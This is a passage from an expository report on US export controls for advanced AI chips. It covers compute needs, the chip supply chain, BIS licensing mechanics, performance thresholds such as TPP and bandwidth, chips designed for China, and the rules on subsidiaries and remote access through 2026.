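# Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips as Strategic and Industrial Policy

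## AI chips, compute and how an export control works

Export controls on AI chips are government rules on which foreign buyers may obtain the processors that train and run artificial intelligence. The United States introduced such rules in October 2022, chiefly to limit what China could buy, and has revised them every year since. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules, grants or refuses permission for individual sales and investigates companies that ship without it. In the second round of rules, BIS (2023) said its purpose was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), finds a clear long-term trend toward tighter control, though it has come "in fits and starts". The government loosened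 the rules for certain chips in the summer of 2025 and again in January 2026.

### What the chips do

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer repeatedly multiplies these parameters by a numerical version of the user's question. An ordinary processor is good at long, varied sequences of instructions. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that multiply and add at the same time, and those two operations are nearly all that a model needs. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, can perform about a thousand trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. People in the field call this processing power compute, whether they count it in operations or in chips.

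Training is the process that sets the parameters. A company starts with random values, gives the model a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with fresh batches of text, each millions of words long, until the model has gone through trillions of words. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one: two operations to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Meta published the figures for Llama 3.1, a model it released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

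6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

An H100 sustains perhaps 400 trillion operations per second on this work, well under its peak, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. At that rate, one chip would have needed about 3,000 years. Meta used some 16,000, which cuts the calculated time to around ten weeks.

Those 16,000 chips had to work together. Each handles a share of the text or a slice of the model, and they have to pool their corrections over the network before the next step can begin. A slow link leaves every chip idle. A buyer who wants to train a large model therefore needs a great many similar chips joined by very fast connections, usually in one building, so a few dozen chips from a broker are a poor substitute.

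Running a finished model, called inference, takes only about two operations per parameter per token, because there are no corrections to compute. A single answer therefore takes little compute, but the parameters have to sit in fast memory while the chip works. At 16 bits each, Llama's parameters fill 810 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so even one conversation takes eleven chips, or about half that if the operator rounds the numbers to 8 bits. With millions of users, and models that write pages of reasoning before they answer, a popular service also needs thousands of chips. Inference is now also part of training. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model makes many attempts at a task and the company rewards the good ones, so much of the compute goes to running the model.

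A country short of chips is limited both in building AI models and in using them. The latest US export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is aimed at both activities.

### Who makes them

Nvidia, based in California, designs most of the world's AI chips. AMD is its nearest American rival, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers. None of the four manufactures its own chips. Their engineers lay out tens of billions of transistors with software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, and send the finished design to a contract manufacturer, called a foundry.

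The foundry prints the design onto silicon in dozens of layers. For the finest layers it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which project the pattern with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells these machines, and it builds their light source in San Diego. Between exposures, other machines deposit, etch and inspect each layer. Three American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, supply much of that equipment, and their main competitor is Tokyo Electron of Japan.

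Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates contract chipmaking. It took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Using the same data, 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, reported that Samsung came second with 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, third with 5.4%. These shares cover all contract chipmaking, including cheap chips for cars and televisions, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. Demand for AI processors kept TSMC's most advanced lines full that quarter. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites supply-chain sources who thought the company's October earnings call showed it asserting its bargaining power more and more openly.

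An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside it and supply data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of this memory. A separate manufacturing step, called advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory on a single base. TSMC leads in packaging too, followed by specialists such as ASE and Amkor.

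More companies are involved after packaging. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, all Taiwanese, assemble the chips into servers, often eight to a machine or several dozen to a rack. Some servers go directly to large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Dell and Supermicro sell others under their own brands to hundreds of smaller data center operators, resellers and leasing firms around the world.

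Concentration makes control possible because a government that wants to block a chip sale has only a few companies to instruct. A Chinese AI company that Nvidia and AMD are barred from supplying cannot simply commission an equivalent design from TSMC, which uses American equipment and is subject to the same rules. It also cannot easily have the chip made in China, because the domestic foundry lacks ASML's best machines. Nvidia, AMD, TSMC and ASML would each take years to replace, and all are large, publicly traded companies with a great deal to lose from breaking US law.

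This leverage is strong early in the supply chain but weak once servers have been sold to several hundred small buyers. The government then has far more people to watch, and each server, worth a few hundred thousand dollars, can be shipped like other freight.

### From control list to license

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Commerce Department to list sensitive goods and forbid their export without permission. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can change these regulations without the usual advance notice and public comment, and often has. Companies complained after October 2022 that they had no time to study the rules. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts.

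An exporter first determines whether the regulations cover a good. They cover goods inside the United States, American goods anywhere in the world, and some foreign goods. The last category matters greatly for AI chips because almost none are made in American factories.

The foreign direct product rule brings a product made abroad under US law if it meets a set of conditions, which BIS lays out by column in its *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table*. The first is that the product was made directly from certain US technology or software, or in a plant where a major piece of equipment is the product of US technology. The other conditions concern what the product is and where it is going or who will receive it. AI chips almost always meet the first condition because the factories that make them use US equipment. The country condition has also become very broad, since the November 2026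 rule kept a worldwide scope for advanced computing goods, according to Morrison Foerster. TSMC in Taiwan can therefore need US permission to ship a chip to a third country, even if no American handles the shipment.

The next step is to classify the product under the Commerce Control List, which gives each sensitive product a number. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and the servers that contain them come under 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its speed and its speed per square millimeter.

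Whether a seller needs a license depends on the number and also on the destination, the customer and the use. For AI chips, the destinations that require one include China and other countries under a US arms embargo, along with a wider group in which BIS sees a risk. Since 2023, a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country has been restricted even when it buys through an office elsewhere. Some uses require a license wherever they take place, if the seller has "knowledge" of them. The regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller who avoids asking obvious questions has no defense. A few license exceptions waive the requirement, including one for goods moving through the manufacturing chain.

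The Entity List names companies, institutes and individuals to whom nobody may send certain American-controlled goods, or in most cases any, without a license. BIS added Huawei in 2019 and a year later wrote a version of the foreign direct product rule for Huawei, after which TSMC stopped taking its orders. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes how BIS reused that design in 2022. BIS applied it to Russia and Belarus as whole countries within a day of the invasion of Ukraine in February, and later that year to other Chinese organizations that it linked to advanced computing or weapons of mass destruction.

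If a sale needs a license, the seller applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The outcome then depends on the review policy that the regulations set for that kind of sale. Officials approve a license under a presumption of approval unless they have a reason to refuse, whereas under a presumption of denial they need a reason to approve and rarely do so. Case-by-case review falls between the two and gives officials wide discretion.

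License review policy affects whether companies apply at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some sales to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies seldom apply when they expect to be denied. The revision also requires the exporter to certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or take foundry capacity away from them, and that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to American customers.

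BIS can also inform a company by letter that a particular product now requires a license, which is quicker than using any of these other instruments. The public may learn of the letter only when the company tells its shareholders, as happened with Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025.

A willful violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of $1 million. For other violations, BIS can impose a civil penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger, without having to prove intent. It can also bar a company from handling American exports altogether, which a server maker would be unlikely to survive. In the November 2026 rule, BIS wrote that countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions or stricter licensing.

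### One server, four buyers

Nvidia's H200, a 2024 chip, has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. US law applies to a server with eight H200s before the server is built, because Nvidia is exporting technology when it sends the chip's design from California to TSMC.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), foundries such as TSMC and chip packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless one of a few exceptions applies. The exceptions depend on whether the Bureau has approved or authorized the chip's designer, or approved the packaging company (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The presumption is meant for unfamiliar designers who may be ordering on behalf of someone else. It isn't needed for Nvidia, whose chips, such as the H200,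 are well known.

The chips are made with American equipment, so they fall under US jurisdiction even in Taiwan, as do the servers a Taiwanese firm builds with them. How the controls apply to a sale then depends on the buyer.

A Japanese company with no restricted parent can buy the server without a license, unless the seller knows it will go into a data center that rents out large amounts of compute to restricted companies. BIS added this condition in November 2026. Until then, renting out compute did not count as exporting. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces that position to a 2009 BIS opinion on cloud computing.

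Until November 19, 2026, a Malaysian company was in the same position as the Japanese one. Buyers in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license unless their headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia quickly told the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and that Dell and Supermicro warned customers there not to expect servers they had already ordered.

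If the Malaysian buyer is the subsidiary of a Chinese company, the parent decides the matter, and BIS presumes denial.

The fourth buyer is in Shanghai. Since January 2026, an H200 sale to China can get case-by-case review, but only if the chips are exported from the United States. Exports from abroad still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). To qualify for that review, chips in Taipei must therefore go first to the United States, so that an independent American laboratory can test a sample, and then to Shanghai. They would presumably incur a 25% tariff on entering the United States, according to the version of the article printed in The Computer & Internet Lawyer, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

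The control continues after delivery. If the Japanese company later sells its server to a Chinese one, that sale is a reexport and needs a license too. A new use in the same building also needs a license, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule applies whether or not the present owner took part in the original purchase. The obligation lasts for the life of the chip, but enforcing it depends on someone noticing the resale or new use. Taiwan's customs records the country to which a server ships, whereas China's records the country that made it, and Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Part of that gap is ordinary servers that are not subject to controls, and the rest may reflect smuggling.

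### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

- October 7, 2022: BIS imposes the first controls on advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment to make them, with China as the target.
- October 17, 2023: BIS redraws the performance limits, extends the license requirement to more countries and brings in foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.
- December 2, 2024: BIS releases the *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls.
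- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some model parameters, most of which, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters did not have to follow until May 15.
- April 2025: The government tells Nvidia that it needs a license to sell China the H20, a slower chip that the company had designed to stay within the 2023 limits.
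- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- July 2025: The government reverses course on the H20, and Nvidia says that it has assurances of licenses.
- December 8, 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China.
- January 15, 2026: The BIS rule that puts the H200 decision into effect comes into force, with case-by-case review for chips up to about that level.
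- May 31, 2026: BIS guidance confirms that a company with a Chinese parent needs a license wherever it is located, though officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap to close, as Tech Times reported in *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).
- November 19, 2026: A new BIS rule extends the controls to remote access through foreign data centers, adds the license requirement for five countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.
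- December 2026: The House includes three export control bills in its final version of the annual defense bill, among them the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and The Business Times, in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), reported on December 9 that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

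## How performance thresholds decide which chips are controlled

Sellers need to be able to tell before shipping a product whether an export rule covers it, so BIS compares a few technical specifications of AI chips with set limits. Since 2022 it has used four: total processing performance, performance density, interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth. The limits are public, and chip designers have repeatedly produced chips that fall just short of them, after which BIS has changed the test.

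### What the four figures measure

Total processing performance (TPP) is a measure of arithmetic speed. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined it as follows, added up over all the processing units on a chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, so it counts as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer number going into the multiplication. Data sheets already give speed in operations, so in practice one multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP either way:

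1,979 × 8 = 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

When a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest figure counts. Nvidia's B300, a top chip of the Blackwell generation, performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 40,000 (5,000 × 8). But Nvidia gave it extra capacity for 4-bit numbers, and its 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second give a higher TPP of 60,000 (15,000 × 4), so 60,000 is the figure used.

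A chip's calculated performance can change a great deal depending on whether skipped operations count and which bit length is used. Nvidia also advertises 3,958 trillion operations for the H100, a figure that assumes the chip can skip half of the parameters because they are zero. BIS uses the lower figure, which assumes no skipping. The 2022 rule defined bit length by the longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 8-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, so two readers could get results that differed by a factor of four. Companies complained that there were several ways to do the calculation, and in 2023 BIS decided to use only the bit length of the inputs.

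Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. The area includes only logic silicon with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that leading foundries have used since the mid-2010s, so a designer can't lower the figure by adding cheap, older silicon. The H100 measures 814 square millimeters, which gives it a density of 19.4.

Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with chips outside its own package, measured in gigabytes per second and added across both directions. It matters most in training, when thousands of chips have to combine their corrections to the model. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the chip and its working memory, and it matters most when the chip runs a finished model. The definitions that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2026 require every link to memory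 to count toward one of the two bandwidths.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |
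| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | about 9 | 896 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | over 30 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

The interconnect column excludes the link to the host computer. Including it would add 64 GB/s for the A100 and 128 GB/s for the H100 but would not change any result below. For the MI325X, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives a TPP of 20,800 because it rounds AMD's 16-bit speed of 1,307 trillion operations per second down to 1,300.

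### The 2022 test and the A800

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a license for China only if it met two conditions. Its interconnect had to reach 600 gigabytes per second, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, had to reach 4,800. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The A100, Nvidia's best chip from 2020 to 2022, has an interconnect of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a product of 4,992, so the bureau almost certainly chose the limits to cover it.

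Within weeks, Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 with its interconnect bandwidth cut to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it released the H800, which kept the full arithmetic speed of the H100 but had less than half its interconnect bandwidth. Slower links make training take somewhat longer, but good engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

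### The 2023 test and the H20

BIS concluded that chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 it dropped the interconnect condition and set these limits instead:

- A chip needs a license if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.
- A data center chip falls into a lower tier if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density between 1.6 and 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density between 3.2 and 5.92. Under the 2023 rule, a seller could ship such a chip to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days, unless officials objected.
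- A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centers is exempt below a TPP of 4,800.

The density conditions exist because several small chips can match the performance of a large one. If Nvidia had cut the A100 in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.0 and it would still need a license. A third of an A100, with a TPP of 1,664, would also need one. The pieces would fall below 1,600 only if the chip were cut into quarters, and a buyer would have to connect four times as many chips to get the same speed.

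Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under these limits. DCD's *US govt imposes restrictions on Nvidia H20s* describes it as a less sophisticated H100 made specifically for China. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the lower tier's threshold of 2,400. Chips below that threshold can still fall into the tier if their density is at least 3.2, but the H20's is 2.9. The density limit made the design expensive, because an H20 uses as much advanced silicon as an H100 but has 15% of the speed.

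Intel planned something similar for its Gaudi 3, which performs 1,835 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 29,400. A 92% cut would bring the Chinese edition to about 2,350, just below the same 2,400 line that Nvidia aimed for. TechNode's *Intel reveals modified-for-China Gaudi 3 AI chips with a 92% performance drop* (2024) attributed the size of the cut to the 4,800 limit, but a cut of 84% would have been enough to get under that limit. According to TrendForce, the Chinese edition was to keep all 128 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.7 terabytes per second.

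### Why a slow chip can run models quickly

Nvidia cut the H20's computing speed to a seventh of the H100's but did not cut its memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and reads from it faster, so it can outperform the H100 at running a trained model.

A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on either an H100 or an H20. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes and perform two operations per parameter. The H100 needs about 21 milliseconds for the reading and less than a tenth of a millisecond for the arithmetic. The H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds for the reading and half a millisecond for the arithmetic. Since a chip can calculate while it reads, the reading time sets the limit, and the H20 can produce at most 57 tokens per second, compared with 48 for the H100.

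The comparison changes when an operator serves many people at once. The chip can read the parameters once for the whole group, so the reading time stays the same while the arithmetic grows with each user. On these figures, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100, and beyond roughly 45 users the H100 produces more in total. Long conversations shift the advantage back toward the H20, because the chip must also read separate notes on each user's text. In training, the chip applies each parameter to thousands of tokens at a time, so arithmetic is the main constraint and the H20 takes nearly seven times as long as the H100.

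Chinese orders for H20s also look much larger when measured by memory bandwidth than by TPP. According to *The H20 Problem*, published by IFP, a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others were waiting for more than 1.3 million H20s. That many H20s equal about 195,000 H100s by TPP, but about 1.5 million by memory bandwidth.

### The bandwidth criteria of April 2025

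NVIDIA (2025) said in a stock market filing that the April 2025 license requirement for its H20 chip also covered any other chip that reached the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also applied to AMD's MI308. The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

BIS appears to have used private letters, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025), so the exact limits have to come from other sources. Intel told its Chinese customers that a chip would need a license if it met any one of three criteria, which The Sun's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* relayed from the Financial Times:

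- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second
- interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100 gigabytes per second
- at least 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two combined

The H20 meets the first and the last by a wide margin, but its interconnect alone is not fast enough.

Intel's figures are probably right, though they don't quite match Nvidia's filing, which suggests a memory bandwidth limit closer to the H20's own 4,000. Intel's three numbers also appear in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), an amendment by Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren that would have written them into law. Nvidia's next designs fit them too. A month after the letters, TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumored with even-more-cut-down H20 AI GPU for China* relayed a report that the company would drastically reduce the H20's memory. Later that year, Nvidia prepared another chip for China, the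 RTX 6000D, with a reported memory bandwidth of 1,398.

### The January 2026 ceiling

The limits set through 2025 determine whether a chip needs a license. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds limits that determine how officials review the application. An export from the United States to China still needs a license, but it can get case-by-case review if the chip has both a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The MI325X is less than half a percent under the TPP limit, so BIS presumably chose 21,000 to include it. The B300 is far above the TPP limit and well above the bandwidth limit.

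There is no limit on interconnect speed or performance density, so a Chinese buyer with an approved license gets the H200 with its full interconnect bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second.

The rule makes it hard to design another chip for the Chinese market alone. It covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it. It also caps exports of a chip to China at half of what American customers have received, so the cap is zero for a chip that no American customer has bought. Read literally, the rule also excludes the H20, although it is much slower than the H200. BIS previously assumed that a chip was as fast as its maker advertised. Now the laboratory that tests the chips must confirm the TPP, both bandwidths and the memory capacity, and the exporter must explain any change to the specifications since launch.

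The next table applies each test to all eight chips, including those that came out after BIS wrote it.

| Chip | Over the 2022 limits | Over the 2023 limits | Over the April 2025 limits | Under the January 2026 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A800 | no | yes | yes | yes, but made for China |
| H100 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| H800 | no | yes | yes | yes, but made for China |
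| H20 | no | no | yes | yes, but made for China |
| H200 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| MI325X | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B300 | yes | yes | yes | no |

These limits apply to individual chips, but a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, so other parts of the rules set thresholds for total computing capacity. BIS restricts the use of chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain overall capacity. For data centers that rent out compute, it has set a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, equal to about 760 H100s.

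### Earlier limits on computer speed

Governments also limited computer exports by speed during the Cold War. The United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc, which covered computers, through a committee called CoCom. In 1977 the US government refused to let Control Data sell the Soviet Union a Cyber 76, one of the fastest machines of its time. By the mid-1980s CoCom was relaxing its rules for simple personal computers, which anyone could buy in a shop.

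In the 1990s, US export rules measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The United States defined a supercomputer as anything above 195 MTOPS in 1991 and raised the figure to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996, civilian buyers in China, Russia and several other countries could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license. The government announced higher limits of 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, which was 27 times the 1996 limit. In 1999, Apple advertised that its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, counted as a weapon under US export rules. In 2006, BIS changed the unit to weighted teraflops and set the first limit at 0.75. The limit had reached 70 by the time of the 2023 chip rule.

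Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, who studied the limits in the 1990s for the Commerce and Defense Departments, argued that a useful limit must be low enough to deny a foreign military the speed its important applications need, and high enough to exclude machines that are on sale everywhere. Once ordinary machines are fast enough for those applications, no limit can do both. Congress's audit office added in 2000 that MTOPS had become a poor measure, because a buyer could link many small computers into a powerful one.

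Something similar is happening at the lower end of the chip rules. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia had to make a slower version for China with a TPP of about 4,700. General-purpose processors are also getting closer to the limits as their designers add units for AI arithmetic. *A Growing Yard*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, notes that Alibaba Cloud advertised an Intel processor of this kind as an alternative to AI chips.

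The precedent of 1990s computer controls applies less well to the most powerful chips. By 2000 many companies around the world could assemble a fast computer from ordinary parts, whereas a B300 has few substitutes and depends on a handful of suppliers. The density limit also makes it harder for buyers to link small chips together as buyers in the 1990s did with small computers.

### Fixed, moving or tied to Chinese production

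A fixed limit becomes stricter over time without anyone changing it. The TPP limit of 4,800 that BIS chose in October 2022 was 30% of the new H100's TPP, but it is only 8% of the B300's. This is the main attraction for people who want the gap between American and Chinese hardware to grow. Banks and Warren took this view in their amendment, which called for denying licenses to any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. A fixed limit also lets exporters know in advance which chips are controlled. The drawback is that it eventually covers game consoles and office servers, and that it stays in place even after Chinese companies can make equally good chips.

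A moving limit keeps the buyer a certain distance behind. The January 2026 ceiling works this way for now, since the H200 and MI325X both date from 2024 and China can apply for chips that are about two years old. But the rule has no formula for raising the ceiling of 21,000, so it will become a fixed limit unless it is revised. The argument for raising it is that American companies keep their Chinese customers, who then have less reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Whether that is a good enough reason depends on the purpose of the control. If the purpose is to stay ahead of China in military strength or in the AI industry, a steady two-year lead may matter a lot. If it is to deny China a particular capability, such as designing a weapon, a lag only delays China getting the compute for it, and buyers can shorten the delay by ordering more chips.

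The last option is to set the limit just above what the target country can make, which is close to Goodman and his colleagues' lower bound. Refusing to sell a chip that the customer can get at home costs the exporter money and barely slows the customer down. The export regulations already contain a mild version of this idea. They allow case-by-case review of sales under the supercomputer and chipmaking controls when a foreign product outside those controls performs the same function.

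A limit based on the best chip a country can make does not account for how many it can make. Suppose Chinese foundries can produce a chip with a TPP of 10,000, but only 200,000 a year, while Chinese companies want two million. Under such a limit, American firms could supply the other 1.8 million, and China would have ten times the compute it could have built alone. To avoid that, BIS would have to consider production volume as well as performance, and production figures are much harder to get than data sheets.

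## Who counts as having access to a chip

The performance limits determine which chips need a license, but a company can use a chip without buying it. A Chinese AI developer that wants the computing power of a thousand H100s can import them, have a foreign subsidiary buy them, rent them from a data center abroad, or pay for answers from a model that someone else runs on them. BIS restricted imports in 2022, purchases by subsidiaries in 2023, and large rentals in November 2026.

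### Four ways to have compute

An importer has the most freedom because it can train any model it likes, store its data at home and keep using the chips if relations with the United States get worse. BIS dealt with imports first, in October 2022, when it began requiring a license to export advanced AI chips to China, including Hong Kong.

A Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Singapore can buy the chips, install them there and let engineers in Beijing log in remotely. The engineers notice little difference from using chips in China, though the local government can inspect the building. For the first year of the controls, the seller needed no license for this, because the license requirement depended on the chip's destination and Singapore was not a restricted one.

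A tenant rents chips from a cloud company, by the hour or for years at a time. It chooses its own software and can train its own models, but when the contract ends it keeps only what it has made.

A customer of a finished model sends in text and gets text back, but can't use the chips to train its own model. It can, however, collect the answers and train a model on them elsewhere, which is called distillation. No BIS rule has required a license merely for answering a Chinese customer's questions. Limits on this kind of access have come mainly from the AI companies. OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

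In the table, "open" means that a Chinese company could get the compute for ordinary commercial use without anyone needing a license.

| What the Chinese company does | From October 2022 | From November 2023 | From November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports chips into China | license | license | license |
| Buys chips abroad through a subsidiary | open in most countries | license | license |
| Rents chips abroad | open | open | license above 12,000,000 TPP |
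| Rents chips in the United States | open | open | open |
| Uses a model that another company runs | open | open | open |

### The headquarters test

BIS closed the subsidiary route in its October 2023 rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, from November 17, 2023, sellers anywhere in the world needed a license to supply a controlled chip to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese no matter how many holding companies are in between.

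The test applies to companies, regardless of the nationality of the people who run them. A startup founded in Singapore by Chinese citizens passes if it has no parent company in China. A company can also relocate, as the AI startup Manus did when it moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025.

For about a year, lawyers could not be sure that BIS still enforced the headquarters test for the most powerful chips. BIS had originally put the test in section 744.23 of the regulations, which deals with how buyers use a product. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* recounts that when the AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide license requirement for these chips in January 2025, BIS moved their headquarters test into section 742.6, alongside the new requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI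 Diffusion Rule, which now contained the test. A seller could therefore argue that Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore was free to buy the chips again.

On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule and so could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, thought the decision probably had little practical effect, since the office cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

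In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that the headquarters test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and had never lapsed. BIS also stated that its promise of non-enforcement covered only sales to unrestricted companies. The license requirement applies to every destination outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS allowed "bona fide" data center operators to keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice, but did not explain who qualified.

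This is the more sensible reading of what BIS meant in 2025, when it was answering complaints from American companies and friendly governments. But the text also allowed the other reading, and BIS took a year to rule it out.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's tiers and caps

The AI Diffusion Rule would have rationed chips by country. The Biden administration announced it on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, and it sorted the world into three tiers:

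- The United States and 18 allies, among them Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could have as many chips as they wanted.
- For countries under a US arms embargo and Macau, BIS would presume denial.
- Every other country could import up to 790,000,000 TPP in total from 2025 through 2027, which is about 50,000 H100s.

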